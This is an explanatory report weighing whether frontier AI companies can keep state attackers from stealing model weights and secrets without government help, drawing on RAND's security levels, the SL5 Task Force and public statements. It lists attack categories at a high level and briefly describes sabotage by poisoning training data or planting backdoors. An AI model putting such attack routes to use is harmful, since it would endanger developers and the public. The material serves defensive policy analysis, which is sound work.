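# Can frontier AI companies keep out the most capable state attackers without government help?

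## What would it mean for an AI company to defeat a top state attacker?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Their most valuable asset is a computer file, which a foreign intelligence service might want to copy or damage. Since 2023, AI developers, former employees and national-security writers have argued that no private company can hold off a determined attempt by one of the strongest services without government help. Some security experts think ordinary good practice would be enough, while others think nothing would be, even with government help. People in this dispute often mean different things by "protect", "state attacker" and "help", so these terms need defining first.

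### What a state would want

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights are attractive to steal partly because training is expensive, citing estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, noted that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

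Algorithmic secrets are the methods used to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "insights" and includes among them network designs, ways of cleaning training data and tricks for running a finished model more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief with enough chips and engineers can use stolen secrets to build better models for several generations, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model.

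Secrets are also tiny. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares roughly two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of valuable recent secrets. (Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but these figures give a ratio of about two billion.) A kilobyte is a few paragraphs of text, which an engineer can remember and take to a new job.

A state might prefer sabotage to theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly considers a company close to automating AI research, where each model could speed up the making of the next. Rival states would have strong reasons to get such a model or to stop the other side from having it. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as the race gets closer, since losing a month might then decide it. Sabotage can be hard to notice. An attacker might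 corrupt training data so that a model slightly underperforms, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen input sets off. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that this danger gets too little attention compared with theft.

RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of model weights. A company could therefore meet the study's highest security standard and still lose other secrets, or train its next model on poisoned data.

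### Why a model in use is hard to guard

AI companies earn their money by running models, so they can't just encrypt the weights, disconnect the disk and lock it in a vault. They keep copies on thousands of machines that answer requests from the internet all day. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and installations that other organizations run themselves. Each setting has its own software, staff and connections.

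Encryption gives model weights only limited protection, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. The main proposed remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs did not aim to withstand physical attack.

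People also need access to the weights. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company worked with them in late 2024. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the model weights, which makes them slow to steal if the hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At one megabyte a second, stealing two terabytes would take 23 days, long enough for a security team to have a fair chance of noticing. At a tenth of that speed, it would take more than seven months. Such limits would not stop the theft of a one-kilobyte secret. RAND's experts argued heatedly over them, with some considering them extremely useful and others considering them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

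### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff at frontier companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights. Most have real-world precedents. RAND sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- stealing or abusing credentials
- breaking the access-control system
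- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy
- attacks peculiar to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- unusual routes to data, such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions
- physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Even if a company's software keeps outsiders out, an attacker could blackmail an engineer who already has access.

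The study then grades attackers by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches a security level to each. The figures are roughly the maximum resources available to an operation in each category.

| Attacker category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
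| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

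An OC5 attacker also has infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal protection in its own country and the power to intercept communications. Its budget for an operation understates the threat, because reusing tools it already owns costs little extra.

The categories describe operations, and one country can run several kinds. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a company faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on how high a priority its model is for one of those governments.

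### The step from SL4 to SL5

RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions. It uses weaker wording for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations.

SL5 requires much stricter measures than SL4. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and a security team that can find unknown software flaws. Those requirements are severe, but a company could meet them and still operate like an ordinary company. SL5 calls for eight layers. Weights outside production must stay on a network with no outside connection, and software and hardware must come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive compartmented secrets. Staff may not connect an outside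 device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical service.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It had no settled way to protect models in public use, and recommended research into specialized hardware for them. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, have since drafted a design. Model weights would be stored in enclaves inside a disconnected network, in buildings that follow the rules for a SCIF (a facility accredited for highly classified work). A physical cap on bandwidth would block bulk theft even if every other defense failed. The group wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put these protections in place within six months of deciding to.

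So someone who says companies can stop state hackers, and has SL4 in mind, may agree with someone who says they cannot stop the strongest ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a report in December 2026 that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of a five-level scale.

The levels are based on expert judgment, and experts disagree about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some of RAND's interviewees believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Completing the SL5 checklist is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has strong security, but poor evidence that it would keep out a top state attacker.

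For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale of five "insight security levels" against the same attackers, with 44 attack vectors. The scale centers on compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret. The top level includes staff with security clearances, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The 20 experts they consulted disagreed about physical measures such as shielded rooms. Most intelligence veterans thought these were essential against states, while some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted they were worth the money. A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for weights and the second for secrets, so a single security score can mislead.

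### How likely, and for how long

No defense is certain to work, so a definition of "defeat" needs a probability and a time period. One workable definition is that the company would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping its best weights from being stolen for two years, even if a top state attacker made stealing them a top priority.

Dean's standard is a 95 percent chance of stopping an OC5 attempt to steal the weights in under two months. This is less strict than it sounds, because the risk accumulates over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent and one attempt every two months, the attacker has a 46 percent chance of getting the weights within two years. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may keep a foothold from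 one to the next and a defender may find it and close the hole, but the length of the period still matters as much as the percentage.

The risk of theft also rises with the number of targets. If three companies hold models of similar quality and each has an 85 percent chance of keeping its weights secure, the chance that at least one loses them is 39 percent, again assuming independence. A state that does not care whose frontier model it gets can attack the weakest company.

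In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage observes that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. He still thinks weights in particular are a good thing to protect, unlike those who regard the effort as hopeless or too damaging to research. Nobody can tell a company's true odds of keeping attackers out from its record, because a company that has seen no theft may have missed one. Most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and officials told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of top state operations they know about.

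### What kind of help, and what it would have to achieve

"Government partnership" covers arrangements that have little in common except that a state takes part. From the least intrusive to the most:

1. The government shares threat intelligence. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, extend its existing voluntary partnerships in threat detection to frontier developers and the data centers that house their weights.
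2. It vets staff. Thiergart and colleagues designed a private vetting scheme with five tiers, but left open whether any private scheme would be enough for SL5.
3. State hackers test the defenses. Thiergart suggested that the intelligence agencies attack companies' systems by agreement, which means showing the government where the weak points are.
4. The company works in cleared facilities. The draft SL5 standard borrows the government's building rules and lets the company's own security chief approve the site. In a cleared facility the government would decide, and could withdraw its approval.
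5. The government protects sites and people physically, with police or troops where private guards would be outmatched.
6. The state runs the project itself, with the company as a contractor or absorbed into it.

Any of these can come with financial support. Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given security level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national program to reach that level.

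We can ask whether each form of government help is useful, necessary or sufficient, and the answers may differ. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the target is an 85 percent chance of keeping the attacker out for two years. If a company could reach 40 percent alone and 60 percent with intelligence briefings, the briefings are useful but insufficient. If it could reach 90 percent alone at enormous cost, government help might make the job cheaper without being necessary. Vetting staff might be necessary but insufficient, because it would not fix flaws in the company's chips.

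Each answer also needs its own evidence. To show that government help is useful, we need to find only one weakness that it reduces. To show that it is necessary, we have to rule out private substitutes, including ones that no company has yet paid for. Sufficiency is even harder to show, and a government's involvement does not prove it. RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies.

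## Who says companies cannot do it alone, and how strong is each claim?

Public calls for governments and AI companies to cooperate on protecting models go back at least to July 2023. Some people ask only for briefings from intelligence agencies, while others want something close to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. Those who say companies need government help make one of three claims. The weak claim is that companies need information or money from a government. The middle claim is that they need powers only a government has, such as checking job applicants against intelligence files, jailing people who leak secrets or threatening a foreign government with retaliation. The strong claim is that only a government-run project could keep out the most capable state attackers.

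Evidence for the weak claim gives little support to the other two. A company that doesn't know which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised needs someone to tell it, but that doesn't mean it needs soldiers at its gate. The weak claim is false if commercial threat intelligence and private capital are enough. The middle claim is false if companies can find private substitutes for the state's powers, and the strong claim is false if a company could keep attackers out by borrowing those powers. All three are claims about need, but people often say "need" when they have shown only that help would be useful.

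### The claim takes shape, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed treating advanced AI as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'", the label the US government gives to sectors such as banking and power, where companies exchange threat information with government agencies. Anthropic wanted AI labs to do the same so that they could "better guard against highly resourced malicious cyber actors". This implies that government help would be useful, but not that companies need it.

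Most of the document covers what companies can do themselves. Its main recommendation is two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and a colleague must approve each request for temporary access. Anthropic wrote that even young labs without large budgets could manage this. It also suggested that the US government write such practices into its contracts with AI companies and cloud providers, and perhaps later make them compulsory. Anthropic was already adopting the practices, so a requirement would have been less of a burden on it than on a rival that had not started.

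In February 2024, a former member of Anthropic's security team made a stronger claim, telling a conference that reaching SL5 would take government intervention. The speaker had worked at Anthropic when the team consisted of two part-timers, and by 2024 ran a nonprofit that studies AI misuse. They argued that only a state can test a company's defenses the way another state would attack them, because hired testers aren't allowed to plant spies on the company's staff or tamper with a supplier it doesn't own. They added that employment law limits how companies may screen applicants, that data centers ultimately need armed guards, and that fewer AI projects would mean fewer places to attack.

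Those are arguments for the middle claim. The speaker's other main argument was that a company that pays for top security falls behind rivals that don't. That is a problem of willingness to pay, which a law binding every company could fix without giving any of them access to a state's powers. The speaker also thought a government acting alone would fail, because the best defensive engineers work at technology companies and agencies struggle to match their pay. The speaker ended by favoring some kind of partnership, possibly including partial nationalization, but didn't say which kind.

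RAND's full study followed a few months later. Much of the later debate relies on two sentences from it: "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and "Realizing all SL5 measures will likely require assistance from the national security community." They form a single bullet point at the end of the SL5 overview, and RAND gives no argument for them there. Because RAND had placed government action outside the study's scope, it doesn't explain which measures need government help, what that help would be, or why a private supplier could not provide it.

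Some of this can be guessed from the list of SL5 measures. One is protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive secrets, and a company trying to match a government standard would naturally turn to the government. Other measures look like things a company could buy, including bodyguards for executives, supervision of everyone with physical access to the weights and formal verification of key hardware (a mathematical proof that a chip does what its design specifies). Because RAND's sentence is about "all" the measures, it would be true even if only one of them needed the state.

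The word "currently" also limits RAND's claim. RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. It concluded that several of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, and it left out any that needed novel research or might prove infeasible. So "not possible" partly meant that some of the measures did not exist yet.

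RAND's experts also didn't all agree with the sentence about the national security community. RAND warned that not every expert supported every conclusion, and the two extreme views among them both count against the sentence. One was that SL3 measures would stop everyone, in which case companies don't need the government for this. The other was that nothing can hinder a top state attacker, so even the government's help wouldn't be enough to protect them. Twenty of the 32 interviewees came from the two sides that would receive or supply the help (14 worked at frontier companies and six were government security specialists), though they are also the people most likely to know.

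### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting an investment firm focused on advanced AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by around 2027. He argued that once China's leaders understood the implications of AGI, AI labs would become the top target of China's intelligence services. He most feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research just as such models began to speed up their own development. He thought China could use the copy immediately, eliminating America's lead, and that both countries would then race with no time to make their systems safe.

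Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they tried. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. But he wrote that security against the full force of a state "will only be possible with government help". He listed what governments have and companies lack: the authority to vet employees intensively, the threat of prison for leaks, physical protection for data centers, and the expertise of agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA).

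This is the middle claim, and the list makes it more specific than RAND's sentence, but the evidence for it is thinner. Aschenbrenner collected past intelligence successes, including breaking into iPhones with only a phone number and getting into a nuclear weapons program whose computers had no outside connection. He also pointed out that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft. These cases show that top attackers are formidable, but they don't compare companies that had government help with companies that did not. One case counts against the claim, because attackers took 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, which runs the vetting system he wanted AI companies to use. Aschenbrenner granted that the government's record is imperfect. He also wrote that he could not properly explain what security for AGI would require, and referred readers to RAND for the best public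 account.

Aschenbrenner attributes the strong version of this claim to an unnamed "high-level security expert working in the field". The expert thought China would probably be able to steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if stealing them were its first priority. In the expert's view, reducing the chance of theft to single digits would take "more or less, a government project".

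That estimate is anonymous and gives no time period or method. The expert also compared only a purely private effort, with a chance of theft above 50 percent, and a government project, with a chance below 10 percent, leaving out a private company with government help. Even if both figures are right, a company with government vetting and intelligence might get the chance down to 15 percent over two years. That would miss the expert's target but meet a standard of keeping the weights safe with 80 to 90 percent probability. The estimate therefore gives some support to the view that companies need help, but much less to the view that the state must run the project.

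Aschenbrenner also gave two explanations for weak security that have nothing to do with state powers. First, a measure that slows research by 10 percent might set a company back against its rivals if it acted alone, even though the country would gain if every company adopted it. Second, he thought secure data centers would take years to design and build. If companies are not trying hard, or have only just begun, their present weakness is little evidence of what they could achieve. Aschenbrenner also used the security argument to support a wider forecast that the US government would take charge of building AGI, so he needed that argument to favor the state.

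### From analysis to policy proposals, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic (2025) went into much more detail in its March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy. It asked for classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and federal standards for securing the clusters of chips that train and run models. It also asked the government to study the stricter security that highly autonomous models might need. It argued that the theft of a single model could undo much of the effect of US restrictions on chip exports, because the thief would get the product of computing power that the US had tried to withhold.

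In the letter, Anthropic asked the government to "partner with industry leaders" to improve security, but it never said that companies would fail without this help. Most of the requests fit the weak claim, and only the clearances involve a power that belongs to the state. Anthropic also had plenty to gain, since the same letter asked for tighter export controls, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry and more government buying of AI.

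A plainer statement appears in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article that The Cipher Brief published in the first half of 2025 about models that companies use internally before release. It says that "AI companies cannot secure these critical assets alone" because they lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources". That sounds like the middle claim, but the article proposes only classified threat briefings, voluntary guidelines, a lead federal agency for the sector and an industry center for sharing information. None of these would give a company the benefit of the state's legal powers over staff or its physical protection. They would be enough only if companies mainly lack information and coordination, rather than the authorities the article says they lack.

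The article's evidence is a series of successful attacks, including a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system and the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets. It also reports, in wording very close to RAND's, that "some experts" think today's commercial products cannot defend internet-connected systems against nation states. IAPS, the think tank that has proposed extending NSA partnerships to AI developers, lists the article among its publications, along with its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, which answered the same White House request as Anthropic's letter. Proposing federal programs is a large part of such a think tank's work.

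Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on government secrecy and leaks, took a harder line in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to make AI companies disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold argued that disclosure does nothing to stop spies, and that asking companies to defend themselves against "a determined, state-level adversary is a recipe for failure". For the riskiest models, he wanted data centers that the government audits, federal vetting of staff, and a classification system that makes models and training methods state secrets. He added that a full Manhattan Project "may not be necessary", so he made the middle claim rather than the strong one.

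Arnold relied mainly on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described cheap attacks on data centers and ways to infer a model's design from a chip's power use. He also quoted a line that leading labs "are the security equivalent of swiss cheese". The same simile appears in *Situational Awareness*, in a passage by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but repeating it does not by itself add evidence. Andreessen went on to write that China was downloading all American AI research every night, which he labeled "my own assumption".

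In *America's Endangered AI* (*Foreign Affairs*, March 2026), security researcher Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, wrote that the growing complexity of AI systems made it "unlikely they can be secured without deliberate intervention from the U.S. government". Some of their proposals would supply what companies lack: clearances for selected staff, officials placed inside labs, and a public threat to answer large-scale AI theft with sanctions, prosecution or cyberattacks. No company could make that threat, so deterrence is a real argument for the middle claim. The other proposals would make companies do more, chiefly through binding minimum rules on weight storage and insider access, but companies can already take those measures without being required to.

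Heiding and Inglis cited a catalog of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and remarked that the United States had failed to protect itself in every one. A catalog of thefts leaves out the attempts that failed, so it shows that theft is common and costly but not how often a serious defense works. Their examples of weak AI infrastructure, if anything, support the case for private expertise. The security companies Wiz and Horizon3.ai and researchers at the University of Toronto found the flaws, and the article reports no attacker who had used them first. Heiding and Inglis also expected security startups to innovate faster than the public sector and to know the field better.

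### What the companies say about their own security

A company's statement about its own limits deserves particular attention, because the company knows its systems better than outsiders do but also has the strongest motive to make excuses. The clearest example concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments first published in September 2023. Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards, including protection against theft, as its models reached set levels of capability. It described the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined.

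Anthropic (2026) dropped that approach for the highest levels in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, its February announcement of version 3.0. It gave three reasons: tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, which weakened the public case for action; the political climate had turned against regulation; and the requirements at the higher levels were "very hard to meet unilaterally". Anthropic said the strongest safeguards in the old policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and quoted RAND's two statements about SL5 as "one illustration" of the difficulty.

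Anthropic's reasoning mixes a coordination problem with a capability problem. "Collective action" could mean that all the leading companies adopt the same costly safeguards so that none loses ground, which would need an agreement or a law. RAND's sentence concerns help from security agencies, which a company might need even if it had no competitors. RAND also wrote "currently" in mid-2024, and Anthropic repeated the claim more than a year and a half later without new evidence that it still held. Because Anthropic had never fully defined its top levels, outsiders cannot check whether they were impossible to reach alone.

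The announcement benefited Anthropic by releasing it from commitments it might have missed. The new policy replaces some hard commitments with public goals, and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. But Anthropic did not simply invent its explanation for the occasion. It says it recognized when it wrote the original policy that some later safeguards would be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. Its example then was preventing states from misusing its models, which is a different task from preventing theft.

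Anthropic activated the security requirements of its third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. It met them without waiting for others and judged the cost reasonable. But Anthropic's report on those safeguards describes the protections for weights as aimed at "non-state threat actors", so they are little evidence that a company could keep out a top state attacker alone. One of Anthropic's new goals is "moonshot R&D" on unprecedented information security, which suggests that it has not given up on improving security privately.

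Anthropic's (2026) tone changed again in June with *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, its proposals for legislation. The security section would require developers to keep a security program that resists outsiders and insiders, test it regularly and report the findings. It mostly asks the state to receive reports and, as the field matures, to support trials of tests that government agencies run or join. It acknowledges that sophisticated states want the weights, but does not say that companies need help to keep them. The framework need not contradict February's announcement that some safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone, because it sets no particular level of protection.

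OpenAI has been more reluctant to say that it can't keep out the most capable state attackers alone. The chapter on protecting weights in its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists tighter access, closer monitoring, checks on suppliers and stronger controls on insiders. The outside help it describes comes from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner on shared defense, and from organizations that test OpenAI's defenses. In a separate chapter, OpenAI asks the government for faster threat intelligence, mainly to catch people misusing its models. An earlier proposal was similar, with six technical measures that OpenAI wanted for securing the computers that hold weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

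OpenAI's paper on its program for building AI infrastructure with other countries describes the company's security as "rooted in collaboration with the U.S. government". The measures it lists are again OpenAI's own, and it promises that nobody will get access to the company's models or systems without its direct approval. OpenAI needed American officials who oversee export controls to accept these foreign projects, so it had good reason not to say that it couldn't guard its models. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it can.

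Most of the evidence about Google DeepMind's view on this question is secondhand. According to Aschenbrenner, its 2024 safety framework set out security levels from 0 to 4, matched to RAND's, with level 4 needed for any real chance of stopping a priority operation by the most capable states. Such a scale describes how much protection a model needs but doesn't specify who has to provide it.

### How the statements compare

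| Date | Speaker | Position | Strength | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Cooperation would help labs "better guard" themselves | Useful, not necessary | None offered |
| February 2024 | Former Anthropic security employee | SL5 needs government intervention, but government alone would fail | Middle | Experience; RAND's interim report and talks with its researchers |
| 2024 | RAND | Completing SL5 "will likely require assistance" | Weak or middle, as the kind of help is unstated | 32 interviews |
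| June 2024 | Situational Awareness | "Only be possible with government help" | Middle; strong in the unnamed expert's view | RAND, past attacks, one unnamed expert |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Asks for intelligence, clearances and standards | Mostly weak, and framed as useful | Value of models to thieves |
| Early to mid-2025 | The Cipher Brief | Companies "cannot" do it "alone" | Middle in wording, weak in its remedies | Past breaches, "some experts" |
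| August 2025 | Arnold | Leaving it to companies is "a recipe for failure" | Middle | Gladstone AI's report |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Top safeguards may be impossible without "collective action" | Unclear: may mean rivals, the state or both | RAND's SL5 sentences |
| March 2026 | *America's Endangered AI* | Security "unlikely" without government intervention | Middle, mixed with a case for regulation | Past thefts, flaws that researchers found |
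| April 2026 | OpenAI | Own controls and private partners protect weights | No claim of need | Own program |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Developers must secure models; joint testing later | No claim of need | None offered |

The middle claim is the most common. The strong claim rests on one anonymous expert's estimate, which Aschenbrenner reported in a single sentence. Even Arnold, who wanted to make models state secrets, doubted that a full state project was necessary.

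### How much independent evidence there is

Seven of the eleven statements say, or come close to saying, that companies cannot do it alone. One is RAND's, and three others openly draw on its work. The former Anthropic employee relied on the interim version of RAND's study and on conversations with its researchers, Aschenbrenner referred readers to the full study, and Anthropic quoted it in 2026. The Cipher Brief article attributes a judgment nearly identical to RAND's to unnamed experts. Heiding and Inglis argued from other material, but RAND thanks Inglis for contributing to its study as an expert. Only Arnold's article has no visible link to RAND, and it relies on a single different report.

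The overlap matters because repetition can be mistaken for independent agreement. If, for illustration, one well-informed judgment doubled the odds that the claim is true, seven independent judgments would multiply the odds by 128, but seven repetitions of the same judgment would still only double them. The real figure is somewhere in between, since the former Anthropic employee and Inglis had experience of their own. Outsiders can't tell whether Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert is a separate source or one of RAND's 32 interviewees.

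RAND's interviews still have some value because they included people who had defended AI companies and people who knew how states attack, and few others could judge the question. But the middle claim depends on whether a well-funded company could obtain each SL5 measure privately. RAND gave its experts a detailed process for rating how feasible each attack was, and reported nothing comparable for that question.

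The speakers have reasons both to make this claim and to avoid it. A company that says it cannot keep out state attackers alone can use the claim to explain gaps in its security and to ask for intelligence, clearances or money. Arnold described security spending as a government "co-investment" that would strengthen the leading labs financially. If governments adopt the programs that think tanks and former officials propose, those proposing them gain influence, and the agencies that run them gain staff and access. But a company that sells AI to banks and ministries also has a commercial reason not to admit that a foreign intelligence service could steal its models, so Anthropic's admission deserves somewhat more weight than its convenience would suggest.

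## What can a government supply that a company cannot get for itself?

RAND's experts did not rate which SL5 measures a company could obtain privately, but two later documents allow a rough test. The draft SL5 standard sets out 43 detailed controls, and Nevo's proposal for a national sprint assigns most of its 15 measures to named federal agencies.

A government can have three kinds of advantage over a company. The law may let only the state do something, such as search intelligence files. The state may know something that companies don't, such as which suppliers a foreign service has compromised. Or it may be willing to pay for something that no company would fund. Only a legal barrier makes the state strictly necessary, since companies can raise money and hire people with the right knowledge, though perhaps not soon enough. Even a legal barrier doesn't always require a partnership, because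 a legislature can sometimes remove it and let companies do the work.

### Warnings of attack

An intelligence agency can intercept a foreign service's messages, break into its computers or recruit its officers, and so learn about an attack before it starts. Commercial security firms mostly learn about attacks from the traces that hackers leave in customers' networks. Government warnings are therefore most useful against attacks that leave no traces there, such as bribing an engineer or tampering with equipment before delivery.

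Government agencies can have the legal power to break into a foreign intelligence service's computers and can warn companies about the operations they discover. Companies can't replace this source of warnings, because such a break-in would be a crime for them. How much the warnings help depends on how many operations the agencies discover and whether the company can act in time. If, for illustration, agencies learned of one operation in three and the company could stop half of those, warnings would prevent one operation in six. An agency may also withhold a warning to protect a source.

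Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to set up a dedicated program to collect and analyze information on threats to AI systems, with regular reports and emergency alerts. The agencies would need to know what is worth stealing, and companies often know that first. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

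### Checks on staff

The US government investigates people before it lets them see classified information. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about their past, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to grant access. The government used to repeat the investigation every five to ten years but has moved to continuous checks, according to Government Executive (2024). The vetting is meant to catch job candidates planted by a foreign service and employees it could bribe or blackmail.

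Thiergart and colleagues designed the closest private equivalent of a security clearance they thought feasible. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", which the company would check against sources it can lawfully use. For the two most sensitive of the five tiers, it would also interview candidates and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

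This scheme's weakness is that a company cannot search intelligence files. It may confirm that a candidate has a cousin in Shanghai or a former business partner in Moscow without learning that the person works for an intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority. They also ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they have in mind.

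Vetting is therefore a strong candidate for something that only a state can supply, but a company would need the government's continuing cooperation only for access to intelligence files. A change in the law would be enough to let the company ask intrusive questions and monitor employees, and Nevo points to nuclear regulation as a precedent for exceptions to employment law.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working revision of the vetting control, describes two ways to screen staff. A formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal authority. The other is a private scheme that companies could use without the government, though it "would benefit greatly" from government information.

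Full clearances might also be a poor fit for AI companies. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that clearances took too long for the industry and that an extremely high proportion of its technical staff were not US citizens, perhaps including people in critical jobs whom companies could not replace. A narrower service might work better. For example, an agency could check a company's list of candidates against its own files and report only whether it had an objection.

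### Why a company cannot clear itself

US rules for contractors require a company to hold a facility clearance before it can receive classified warnings or any other classified information. The clearance is a decision about the company as well as its building. A contractor "cannot apply for its own" clearance, according to the rules in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A government contracting office or another contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it.

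The sponsor must also show that the company needs classified information. In DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, a guide for sponsors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency explains that it checks for a legitimate need connected with a classified contract. The company must then meet further conditions:

- It is organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories.
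- It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct.
- Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official hold clearances.
- Foreign owners or investors do not have an unacceptable degree of control or influence over it.

Permission to store classified material on the premises is a separate decision.

The clearance rules make sense for their purpose, which is to protect the government's secrets when contractors handle them, not a contractor's own secrets. A frontier company's weights are normally its private, unclassified property, so wanting to guard them does not count as a government need. The company therefore can't get the clearance it needs to see classified warnings until the government has its own reason to show it something classified.

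The same obstacle applies to individual employees. In a separate study of federal vetting, RAND explains that applicants for a security clearance must have an agency sponsor and need classified information for their official duties. An engineer who works only with unclassified weights doesn't qualify, even if those weights are worth more to a foreign intelligence service than most classified documents.

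A defense contract can justify clearances for the people and sites it involves, but not for everyone else with access to the same model. A company might have a cleared team serving the Pentagon in one building and uncleared researchers using the same weights in another.

A company can receive warnings without a classified contract if the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) admits it to a program for certain private sectors. The program can clear people in those sectors and share classified information with them to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. DHS handles much of the security administration that a contractor would otherwise do itself.

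The government can also bring clearances to companies for its own reasons. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering rules for AI research on code-breaking. The rules could require clearances and give the agency a first look at the findings. They would get some company researchers vetted, but the NSA would choose which ones and attach conditions.

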